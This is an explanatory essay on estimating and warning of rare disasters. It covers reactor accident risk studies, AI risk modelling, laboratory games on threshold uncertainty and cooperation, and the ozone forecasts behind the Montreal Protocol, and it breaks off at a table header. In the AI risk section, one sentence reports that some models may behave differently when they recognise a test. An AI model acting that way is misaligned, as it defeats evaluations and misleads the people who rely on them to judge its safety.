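ARIA's *From signals to decisions* (2026) sets out a chain that runs from ocean instruments and measurements of Greenland's meltwater, through forecasts for the coming years and decades, to possible responses. Such forecasts are easier to check than a predicted tipping date, so forecasters can build up a track record. After talking to officials, financiers and people in the fishing industry, the programme's directors changed their main question from when the system might tip to which decisions depend on the risk and when it becomes too late to make them. They plan to test a first version on a real decision in late 2027 and to have a basic working system by 2030. They do not promise an exact date for a collapse, and they accept that a reliable warning may prove impossible.

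## Estimating the risk of rare accidents at nuclear reactors

Unlike forecasters of the Atlantic circulation, nuclear engineers can study many similar systems, whose pumps, valves and generators fail often enough that engineers can count the failures. The accident they most want to prevent is a core melt. A reactor's core holds about 100 tons of uranium. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. If the cooling then fails for long enough, the fuel melts and radioactive material may escape.

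### What an accident-free record can show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. According to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), commercial reactors of the main American types had by then run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a core melt. This record puts an upper limit on the risk but doesn't show how far below that limit the risk is.

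If the chance of a melt is p per reactor-year, the chance of having none in n reactor-years is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When n is large, that value is about

p = 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three (the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3). For 200 reactor-years, the bound is 1.5% a year, or 1 in 67. At that rate, the hundred reactors that the NRC expected to be running by about 1980 would have had a core melt every eight months on average. To bring the bound down to 1 in 20,000, the industry would have needed 60,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take a hundred reactors six centuries. The rule assumes that every reactor-year carries the same risk, independent of the others, which is doubtful when designs differ and machines age.

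Another option was to ask experts, as the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did in 1957. It polled them about a hypothetical worst case and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission admitted that nobody knew or ever would know the exact figure.

### Event trees and fault trees

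In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a study to calculate the risk of a reactor accident from the failure rates of the reactor's parts. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. Their report was the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team borrowed two kinds of diagram from the American defence and space programmes. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

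Suppose a reactor loses grid power once every ten years. Either of two diesel generators can then supply the electricity it needs. If both fail, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can still cool the core. The event tree has one path to core damage, in which the grid, both generators and the pump all fail.

The fault tree supplies the probability for the generators. A generator fails if it does not start (3% of the time) or if it overheats (2%), so it fails about 5% of the time. Emergency power fails only if both generators do. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. If the pump also fails 5% of the time, the frequency of core damage is

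0.1 × 0.0025 × 0.05 = 0.0000125 per year

or once in 80,000 years. Engineers don't have to wait that long to check the inputs, because they can test generators and pumps every month.

The weak point is the word "independent". Suppose that a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables every generator at once, such as contaminated fuel or a flood. The chance of losing all emergency power changes as follows:

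| | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 400 | 1 in 8,000 |
| A tenth of failures shared | 1 in 143 | 1 in 196 |

With two generators, the shared cause nearly triples the risk of a blackout. Adding a third generator would make a blackout 20 times less likely if failures were independent, but with the shared cause it lowers the risk by only about a quarter.

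### The 1975 estimate and its critics

Rasmussen's team examined thousands of accident paths and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, 300 times lower than the upper bound from the operating record. They gave a margin of error of a factor of five either way. A summary for the public said that accidents at a hundred reactors were no more likely than a meteorite to kill a thousand people in a given year, but it counted only deaths soon after the accident.

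After two years of controversy, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that its margin of error was too small, but could not say by how much.

The risk of a rare reactor accident is hard to estimate partly because several parts can fail from a shared cause. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, and Rasmussen's team needed the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures have a cause that also disables the other two rods, all three fail once in a million attempts. The team took the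 geometric mean of these two estimates, which is one in a billion. Their ordinary average is about one in 2 million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and they recommended giving a range when the data cannot support a single number.

They preferred an estimate based on experience. During a test in Germany, staff had found the whole shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system would be out of order about 6 of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it. That is four to five times the 1975 estimate.

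Other errors probably made the estimate too high. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, and the staff saved the reactor by improvising. The study made little allowance for improvisation, because nobody knew how to quantify it. But it also treated fires as a minor source of risk.

Some analysts thought the errors that made the estimate too high were larger than those that made it too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the 1975 figure was most likely 12 times too high and could not be as much as four times too low. But it also found the margin of error 13 times too small, so both sides agreed that the estimate was much less precise than it looked. The NRC then announced that it no longer regarded the study's figure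 for overall risk as reliable, in a statement quoted by the anti-nuclear organisation WISE.

Lewis and colleagues had more confidence in the study's findings on the relative importance of different accidents. Rasmussen's team had found that ordinary disturbances, small leaks and human error contributed substantially to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

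### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A disturbance, a leak and a human error combined at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the cooling system. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A misleading gauge reading made the system appear full, so the operators shut off the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and its core was undamaged.

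An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had supplied the reactor, warned colleagues in writing that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He asked the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This reactor, also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox, was running at nearly full power. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, the operators again cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted.

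The incident at Davis-Besse was a precursor, meaning an event in which part of the chain of failures that leads to a serious accident occurs. It gave the industry 18 months' warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny later found that both the reactor's manufacturer and the NRC had investigated the incident without alerting other plants to the operators' mistake.

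### Counting partial accidents

Lewis and colleagues had urged the NRC to analyse precursors with the same tools as the 1975 study. The NRC ordered Oak Ridge National Laboratory to do so in June 1979, ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They screened about 19,400 incident reports that plants had filed between 1969 and 1979, studied 529 in detail and identified 169 precursors. For each precursor, they calculated a conditional probability of core damage, the chance that damage would have followed given what had already gone wrong.

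For example, suppose that the grid and both generators fail at the invented two-generator reactor, but the steam-driven pump works. Only the pump prevented core damage, and it fails 5% of the time, so the conditional probability of core damage is 5%. Suppose instead that the grid stays up, but an inspector discovers that both generators had been broken for a month. The chance of losing the grid in that month was about 1 in 120, and the pump would then have failed 5% of the time, so the conditional probability is 1 in 2,400.

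Minarick and Kukielka classed a precursor as significant if its conditional probability was at least 1 in 1,000. Fifty-two precursors met that threshold, and about 38% of them involved human error.

They estimated the accident frequency by essentially adding up these probabilities and dividing the sum by the number of reactor-years, so ten incidents with a conditional probability of 10% each count as much as one accident. The result was between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate.

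The two figures measure slightly different things, since fuel can be severely damaged without melting. About half of the new estimate came from Three Mile Island, which counted as a complete accident. Even so, the gap is large. Many of the failure rates that Minarick and Kukielka derived from real incidents were within a factor of ten of the 1975 rates, which they considered reasonable agreement. But the estimate for an accident path multiplies several such rates, so tenfold errors in two of them can make the result wrong by a factor of a hundred.

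The new estimate was uncertain too. In a preface, the director of the Oak Ridge centre warned that it could be two to three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. He asked whether anyone could say if, given the conditions of early 1979, an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected every four years or every hundred.

It is also hard to judge how else an accident might have gone. In the Browns Ferry fire, the last four relief valves failed after five and a half hours. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner, when the reactor needed them more. But the valves failed because heavy use had exhausted their compressed air. Lewis and colleagues objected that the same reasoning would give a car that covers 250 miles on one tank of petrol a 15% chance of covering 500 on the next.

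The NRC did not adopt the precursor estimate. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, NRC official Novak told a licensing appeal board that changes the NRC had already required should remove about 85% of the risk. That would leave a risk of between 1 in 3,900 and 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, still 5 to 14 times the 1975 estimate. The next report in the series, Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, found a lower frequency for 1980 and 1981, although not all the improvements were statistically significant.

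About a hundred American power reactors have run for more than forty years since Three Mile Island without another such accident. By the rule of three, roughly 4,000 reactor-years without one put the 95% upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 1,300 per reactor-year. The risk since 1979 has therefore almost certainly been lower than the precursor estimate for the 1970s, either because the safety changes worked or because that estimate was too high. The record is consistent with both the reduced figure implied by Novak's memo and the original 1 in 20,000, and is still far too short to show which is closer.

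### Which accidents led to treaties

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened its rules on operator training, emergency planning and control room design. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from incidents like the one at Davis-Besse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began sending safety teams to countries that asked for them. No treaty followed, probably because little radioactivity had escaped and the United States could fix most of the failings on its own.

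After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days, until workers at the Swedish plant of Forsmark detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, states meeting at the IAEA adopted two binding conventions, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Analysts have proposed five conditions for such agreements, and one of them, an existing institution, was especially important here. Both Cold War blocs already belonged to the IAEA, which had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had texts to work from.

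The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply the information they need to protect people, including the likely cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather and the results of radiation monitoring.

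The convention sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident and no penalty for failing to report one. The state that had the accident is also the first to judge whether it could affect other countries. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to. The convention also sets no safety standards for reactors.

The convention can give neighbours more time to respond to an accident, but its largest gap for early warning is that governments do not have to report precursors, which could signal that an accident has become more likely. An incident like Davis-Besse, where no release was expected, would not trigger the convention. States share reports of such incidents through a separate, voluntary system.

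In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and disabled nearly all its emergency generators at once, and three cores melted. Lewis and colleagues had listed tsunamis in 1978 among the events that could cause several systems to fail together. However, a list of hazards doesn't give the probability of a tsunami on a particular coast, and it protects a plant only if someone builds the plant to withstand them.

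The IAEA's members first agreed on a non-binding action plan. In 2015, they considered a Swiss proposal to add stricter safety requirements to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that relies mainly on governments reviewing one another's reports, but they settled for a non-binding declaration. One likely reason is cost, since stricter standards could have obliged owners to rebuild old plants, while a duty to report accidents costs little unless one happens.

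### Applying the method to AI

Some researchers now estimate the risk of AI disasters in a similar way. They take a scenario, such as a criminal group using AI to break into a company's network, and divide it into steps. They then estimate the chance of success at each step with and without AI, and combine these estimates with the number of attempts and the damage each would do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the obstacles to this work.

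The first difficulty is that AI modellers have no input comparable to the measured failure rate of a pump. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, can show that a capability exists, but not how often people will use it or how much harm will follow. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Incident records are incomplete, and databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI, it also becomes harder to know the baseline, which is how often they would have succeeded without it.

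That leaves expert judgement, but few people understand both AI and, for example, biological weapons. Some modellers have used language models to simulate the experts. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the models making the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed.

The steps of an attack are not independent either. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from defenders, so the model's skill is a shared cause of success at both steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a new model is equally likely to be weak, succeeding at each step 10% of the time, or strong, succeeding 90% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, so an analyst who treats the steps as independent multiplies 50% by itself five times and gets 3%. The true chance is about 30%, because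 the model has a 50% chance of being strong, and a strong model completes all five steps 59% of the time.

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current models of AI risk nevertheless assume that the quantities in them are independent. Accounting for dependence takes a lot of data, because even ten quantities form 45 pairs that might be related. Unlike reactor parts such as pumps, people also adapt. When defenders close off one route, attackers look for another, so a diagram of a typical attack may soon be out of date.

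Modellers can analyse only a few of the possible scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound on the risk than to a best estimate. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but a government needs an upper bound to set a limit on acceptable risk. Nobody can check the totals against outcomes either, because the modelled catastrophes have not happened and Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented.

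The modellers reply that waiting for enough disasters to validate a model would defeat its purpose, which is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty. They propose building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If estimates of the expected damage vary between models but the same safeguard reduces it most in each, the ranking of safeguards may still be usable. They would also test parts of a model separately, for example with controlled trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers.

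The nuclear record partly supports this reply, since the 1975 study was more useful for identifying important kinds of accident than for its estimate of the overall probability. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they share a mistake, such as treating related steps as independent. Rasmussen's team also had failure data for many reactor components, and the precursor programme had thousands of incident reports.

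Participants in the AI workshop wanted to build a comparable record. They suggested that a neutral organisation collect reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation, where companies had been reluctant to share data directly with regulators. They also suggested legal protection for developers who disclose a danger before they have a remedy.

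## Experiments on when a warning makes groups cooperate

Economists and psychologists can test whether a better warning makes groups cooperate by running a simplified negotiation many times, giving some groups a precise warning and others a vague one. Real negotiations, such as those after Chernobyl, can't be rerun this way. In the experiments, a disaster means only that participants lose a small amount of money, but the experimenters know exactly how large the danger is, which climate scientists and diplomats never do.

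### The threshold game

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a game in which ten players, representing countries, buy poker chips to avert a catastrophe for their group. Each player can buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 each, which represent ordinary cuts in emissions, and ten expensive chips at €1 each, which represent removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought pays each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's total falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15.

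Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 chips. If each buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, everyone turns a starting budget of €11 into €12.50. If nobody buys any, everyone ends up €4 in debt, which the organisers deduct from a separate €20 allowance. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. When the others buy nothing, one player's 20 chips can't reach the threshold, and even a cheap chip costs its buyer twice what it pays back. All the players prefer the safe equilibrium, so they only need to trust one another enough to choose it.

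An uncertain threshold can remove the safe equilibrium. In this version, the threshold is a random number between Q_min and Q_max, with every value equally likely, and the players learn it only after paying. The group must buy Q_max chips to be certain of safety. A player in a group about to do this might consider buying one fewer expensive chip.

- The player saves the chip's price, c_B, but gives up the payment b that the chip would have brought. The gain is c_B − b, or €0.95.
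- The chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 1/(Q_max − Q_min). With a loss of X, this costs the player X/(Q_max − Q_min) on average.

The player sticks to the plan if the second amount is at least as large as the first. Rearranged, the condition is

Q_max − Q_min ≤ X/(c_B − b)

With Barrett and Dannenberg's numbers, the right-hand side is 15/0.95, or about 15.8. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, withholding a chip saves a player €0.95 but costs €1.50 in added risk, so players have no incentive to withhold. If it lies between 140 and 160, the added risk costs only €0.75, so a player gains by withholding.

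In that second case, a player who withholds all six of the expensive chips in a fair share saves €5.70 in return for a 30% chance of losing €15, which is a good bet for one player. If all ten players do this, catastrophe is certain, and each saves €6 on chips but loses €3 in chip payments as well as the €15. Beyond the dividing line of 15.8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium is for everyone to buy nothing, although full safety would still be best for the group.

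A forecaster can narrow the range, but under the formula a cheaper remedy can also make up for a vaguer forecast. If the expensive chips cost €0.60 instead of €1, the line would move to about 27, and a range of 20 would be narrow enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters less, because only the average loss enters the calculation, and Barrett and Dannenberg had found in an earlier experiment that this uncertainty did not change what players did.

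### What 500 students did

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the prediction on 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, with ten groups of ten in each of five treatments. The average threshold was 150 in every treatment, and only the range differed. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding, and then each player contributed once. A computerised spinning wheel set the threshold.

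| Threshold | Average chips bought per group | Result | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups safe | 98% |
| 145–155 | 154 | 4 groups certainly safe, 6 with a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117 | No group safe | 55% |
| 135–165 | 113 | No group safe | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77 | 1 group with a 7% chance, the rest not safe | 18% |

The largest fall came between ranges of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. Players' guesses about the threshold and their attitudes to risk hardly differed between treatments, so a misunderstanding of the odds is unlikely to explain the fall.

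Pledges became a less reliable guide to contributions as uncertainty about the threshold grew. The average pledge rose slightly, from 14.7 chips with a known threshold to 15.8 with the widest range, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. When asked to explain their pledges, 17% of players with a known threshold said they mainly wanted to encourage others to contribute, compared with 66% of players with the widest range. Ambitious promises about a danger whose threshold is uncertain may therefore be a sign that each party hopes the others will contribute.

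The theory was less accurate about how many chips players would buy. It predicts that players beyond the line will buy nothing, but many bought their ten cheap chips, often as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the prices and the loss the same throughout, so their results show a break somewhere between 10 and 20 but don't show whether it would move if X or the price of a chip changed, as the formula predicts.

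### A warning halfway through

Governments have usually been negotiating for years by the time a warning reaches them. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore spread the game over ten rounds. The 240 participants, recruited at an Australian university, played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could contribute $0, $2 or $4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money.

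Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Two more sets of groups started with that same range and received a surprise warning after the fifth round. The warning narrowed the range by 70% for one set, to between $84 and $156, and by 90% for the other, to between $108 and $132.

The wide warning made no significant difference. Groups that received it contributed $109 on average, compared with $101 for groups without a warning, and 40% of them reached $120, compared with 30%. The narrow warning raised average contributions to $124, slightly more than the $119 from groups that had known the threshold all along. It also raised the share of groups reaching $120 to 70%, compared with 90% of the groups that had known the threshold.

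The evidence that the narrow warning prevented catastrophes is weaker than the evidence that it raised contributions. With ten groups per treatment, the difference between 30% and 70% was not statistically significant. In the first half, before receiving the narrow warning, those groups had also contributed about as much as the certainty groups, so they may have been slightly more cooperative to begin with.

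Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning reached $132, the amount that guaranteed safety, although it would have cost each player only $2 more than a fair share of $120. Hurlstone and colleagues describe this as a failure to take precautions, but self-interest also explains it. At $132, each player has $18 left and would lose $16.20 of it in a catastrophe. Withholding a dollar raises the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 24, an average loss of about $0.68, so contributing the last few dollars costs a player more than it saves. Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicted that self-interested players would stop at about $125, which leaves a 30% risk.

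Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change* sums up the result as a rule that forecasters must locate a threshold to within about 10% of its true value. The 10% figure applies only to the game that produced this result. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the threshold was between 140 and 160, within 7% of the average, yet every group failed. How precise a warning must be depends on how much the players stand to lose and how much it costs them to prevent the loss.

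### A warning that brings the threshold closer

New evidence can also show that a threshold is nearer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) tested the effect of such evidence on 750 people recruited online, in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens worth £0.50 each, and the other rules were much the same. Two sets of groups started with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, one set learned that the threshold was now between 135 and 165 tokens, and the other that it was between 145 and 155. In both cases the average threshold rose from 100 to 150 tokens, which Hurlstone and colleagues compare to learning that dangerous climate change begins near 1.5°C of warming rather than 2°C.

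| Threshold the groups faced | Groups reaching 100 tokens | Groups reaching 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100, known from the start | 100% | not compared |
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | not compared |
| 150, known from the start | nearly all | 64% |
| 100–200 throughout | nearly all | 28% |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 96% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |

(The paper gives 90% where the table has 96%, but 25 groups cannot produce 90%, and the reported significance test fits 24 groups out of 25.)

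The warnings made groups contribute much more. Nearly all groups passed the old threshold, but most missed the new one. Their success rates at 150 tokens were not significantly higher than those of groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the beginning.

Lead time was part of the problem, because by halfway each group had contributed about 60 tokens, as the model predicted, and the rules allowed it to add at most 100 more. Reaching 150 then required another 90, so almost everyone had to contribute the maximum in every remaining round. Complete safety in the 135–165 treatment required another 105, which was impossible.

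Even groups that knew about the high threshold from the start failed 36% of the time. Players had to give up three-quarters of their money to reach it, which made trusting the others riskier. A player who pays a fair share of 30 tokens keeps 10 if the group succeeds and 1 if it fails, while a player who pays nothing keeps 4 if the group fails. If one missing share makes the group fail, paying makes sense only when the chance that everyone else will pay is above one in three, compared with one in nine when the threshold is 100 tokens. Even a perfect forecast can't remove this risk, because players would still be unsure whether the others will pay.

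Uncertainty alone did less harm than in earlier experiments. When the average threshold was low, groups that knew only that it lay between 50 and 150 tokens contributed about as much as groups that knew it was 100, although one in five still fell short of 100. Hurlstone and colleagues think the most likely reason is that their range was narrower than in earlier games of this kind. By their model, a group acting together should aim for about 119 tokens under this uncertainty, as insurance. Barrett and Dannenberg list twelve earlier threshold experiments, one of which found that uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low. A vague warning may therefore be good enough when the danger takes little effort to avoid.

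In the experiment, pledges made halfway through the game predicted what groups finally contributed, but pledges made at the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues recommend requiring countries to submit new climate pledges after a precise warning.

### How far the results apply to diplomacy

Unlike countries, the laboratory players were equal. The dividing line depends on how much a player stands to lose, so it would differ between players in a mixed group. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player who would lose only €5 has a dividing line at 5.3 chips and would hold back even when the threshold lies between 145 and 155. Countries can also refuse to join an agreement. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) uses a theoretical model with unequal regions and finds that staying outside a climate coalition can become more tempting as temperatures rise, because members have to restrain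 their emissions more than outsiders do.

The players had also been told that every value in the range was equally likely, whereas oceanographers still dispute whether realistic warming could tip the Atlantic circulation at all. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found groups do worse when they don't know the probabilities, while others found no significant effect.

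More importantly, every laboratory warning was true, and the players had no reason to doubt it. Real warnings of rare disasters are often false alarms, and governments know this. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, interviewed 217 policymakers at the Paris climate conference, more than half of them negotiators. They asked the policymakers how much warming they expected by 2100, then showed them climate models' forecasts. The policymakers revised their expectations towards the forecasts less than a comparison group of business students did, although they revised them more when shown each model's estimate as well as the overall range. If experiments on students overstate how readily diplomats accept a forecast, a warning precise enough to work in the laboratory may not work in a real negotiation.

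Small stakes may increase cooperation, since people may be more generous with €1 than a finance ministry is with €1 billion. Some of the contributions beyond the dividing line probably came from generosity, although in theory only the ratio between the loss and the cost of avoiding it matters, not their size. The results are not confined to students. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) reports a fishing game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced a threshold. Unlike students, they had experience of making a living from shared stocks.

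In real disputes, companies that would lose from an agreement have a reason to make a threshold look more uncertain than it is, an incentive no player in these games had. Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, simulated a population whose members could pay to learn the threshold and pass the information on. The information helped groups avoid disaster when it was cheap but made them less successful when it was expensive. False information did damage, especially when it came from well-connected members, and large campaigns brought cooperation close to collapse. Members who had paid to learn the threshold kept false information from spreading far, and cooperation recovered once its sources were gone. The simulated members simply copy whoever is doing well, so the result gives reason to expect that lobbying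 matters but doesn't measure how much.

Most of these differences suggest that the laboratory results are too optimistic about cooperation between states. The main exception is that the players could not punish anyone for breaking a pledge, while states can impose tariffs, withhold aid or exclude one another from markets.

### When the uncertainty stays wide

Barrett and Dannenberg treat the catastrophe as a punishment that nature imposes on groups that do too little. The threat of it deters players only when they know fairly precisely where the threshold is. As an illustration, they cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets tipped in the past somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. If the next tipping point lies in the same range, countries would do best to stay below 350, a level they have already passed. But the model predicts that they will go past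 550 unless the loss is large enough to outweigh the uncertainty.

They conclude that when uncertainty remains large, an agreement needs penalties that countries impose themselves, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Hurlstone and colleagues reach the same conclusion. In 2025 they suggested tariffs on countries that do too little to cut emissions, and after the 2026 experiment they described early warnings as at best a complement to such measures.

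The game's payoffs show that a better forecast lowers the penalty an agreement needs, even if the forecast is too vague to make countries cooperate without one. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a player who withholds an expensive chip gains €0.95 and loses €0.75 in added risk. A fine of €0.20 per withheld chip would cancel the net gain and make safety an equilibrium again. With a range of 100 to 200, the added risk costs the player only €0.15, so the fine would have to be €0.80.

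None of the three experiments included a penalty, so the case for enforcement rests on the theory and on precedents such as the Montreal Protocol. A penalty also has to be credible. Trade restrictions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their targets, and a government that doubts the others will impose them has the same reason not to cooperate as it would without them.

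## How uncertain ozone forecasts led to the Montreal Protocol

Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for enforcing agreements with trade restrictions. The Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Governments adopted the Protocol in 1987, even though the leading forecast of damage to the ozone layer had doubled and then fallen by about four-fifths over the previous eleven years, and nobody had yet proved what was destroying ozone over Antarctica.

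### How chemists turned emissions into a forecast

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), argued that they would therefore last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. Each atom would then destroy ozone in a two-step cycle:

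Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step turns an ozone molecule into ordinary oxygen, and the second releases the chlorine, which can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 10,000 ozone molecules this way.

To turn this mechanism into a forecast, modellers had to estimate how much gas escaped, how it moved upwards, how fast light broke it down and how the fragments reacted. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (1977) describes these stages. The build-up of the gas is the easy part. If emissions stay at E a year and a molecule lasts τ years on average, the amount B in the atmosphere levels off when the yearly loss, B/τ, equals E:

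B = E × τ

At constant emissions, the atmosphere eventually holds 100 years' worth of a gas with a 100-year lifetime. If it holds only 15 years' worth so far, it loses the equivalent of 15% of a year's emissions each year, so emissions would have to fall by 85% to stop the amount from rising. Even if emissions stopped completely, half the gas would remain after 69 years. A government that waited for visible damage would therefore have to live with it for generations.

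The chemistry was harder to forecast because dozens of reactions release chlorine or bind it in compounds that don't destroy ozone. Most early models treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, averaged over the globe, and used laboratory measurements for the speed of each reaction. An error in one of those speeds could change the forecast substantially.

### Four estimates in eight years

The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the first two, and the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* gives the other two.

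| Year of report | Predicted eventual ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5%, half of it within 30 years |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

The rise came largely from one reaction, between hydroperoxyl (HO₂) and nitric oxide (NO). Chemists found that it was more than ten times as fast as they had thought, which roughly doubled the predicted ozone loss from CFCs, according to *Revised estimates for ozone reduction by shuttle operation*. The reaction produces hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid, a compound in which chlorine is harmless to ozone. New measurements of other reactions, including some that remove hydroxyl, later lowered the estimate.

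The forecasts changed because the laboratory data improved; nobody had yet seen the ozone layer respond. The 1976 panel had put the uncertainty at roughly 2% to 20%, which included all the later estimates. Governments would have done better to plan for that range than to follow each new central estimate.

Even the low forecasts of ozone loss implied many extra cases of skin cancer. A 1982 Academy report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 extra cases for each 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, a 2% loss would cause at least 24,000 extra cases, and a 16.5% loss up to about 500,000. A US federal task force had concluded in 1975 that the country should restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the concern, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using them. Some precautions were cheap enough to justify whether the loss was 2% or 16.5%. The United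 States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, since other propellants cost no more, and Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps.

Other governments interpreted the same science differently. According to Jacobs, a British government report found that ozone was so poorly understood that such estimates were of doubtful significance. In November 1979, the ozone committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) met in Paris to consider the new American report and other national studies. The committee gave governments a forum to debate the forecasts years before they were ready to negotiate limits.

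### The hole that the models missed

The talks that followed produced the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed governments to do research and exchange information but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and each proposal was roughly what that side had already done at home.

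Two months later Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that about 40% of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing each spring. No model had predicted anything like it. Farman's team had at first suspected their instrument. NASA's software had flagged the very low satellite readings as possible errors, and filtering out such readings can hide the first signs of something new.

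| Date | Event |
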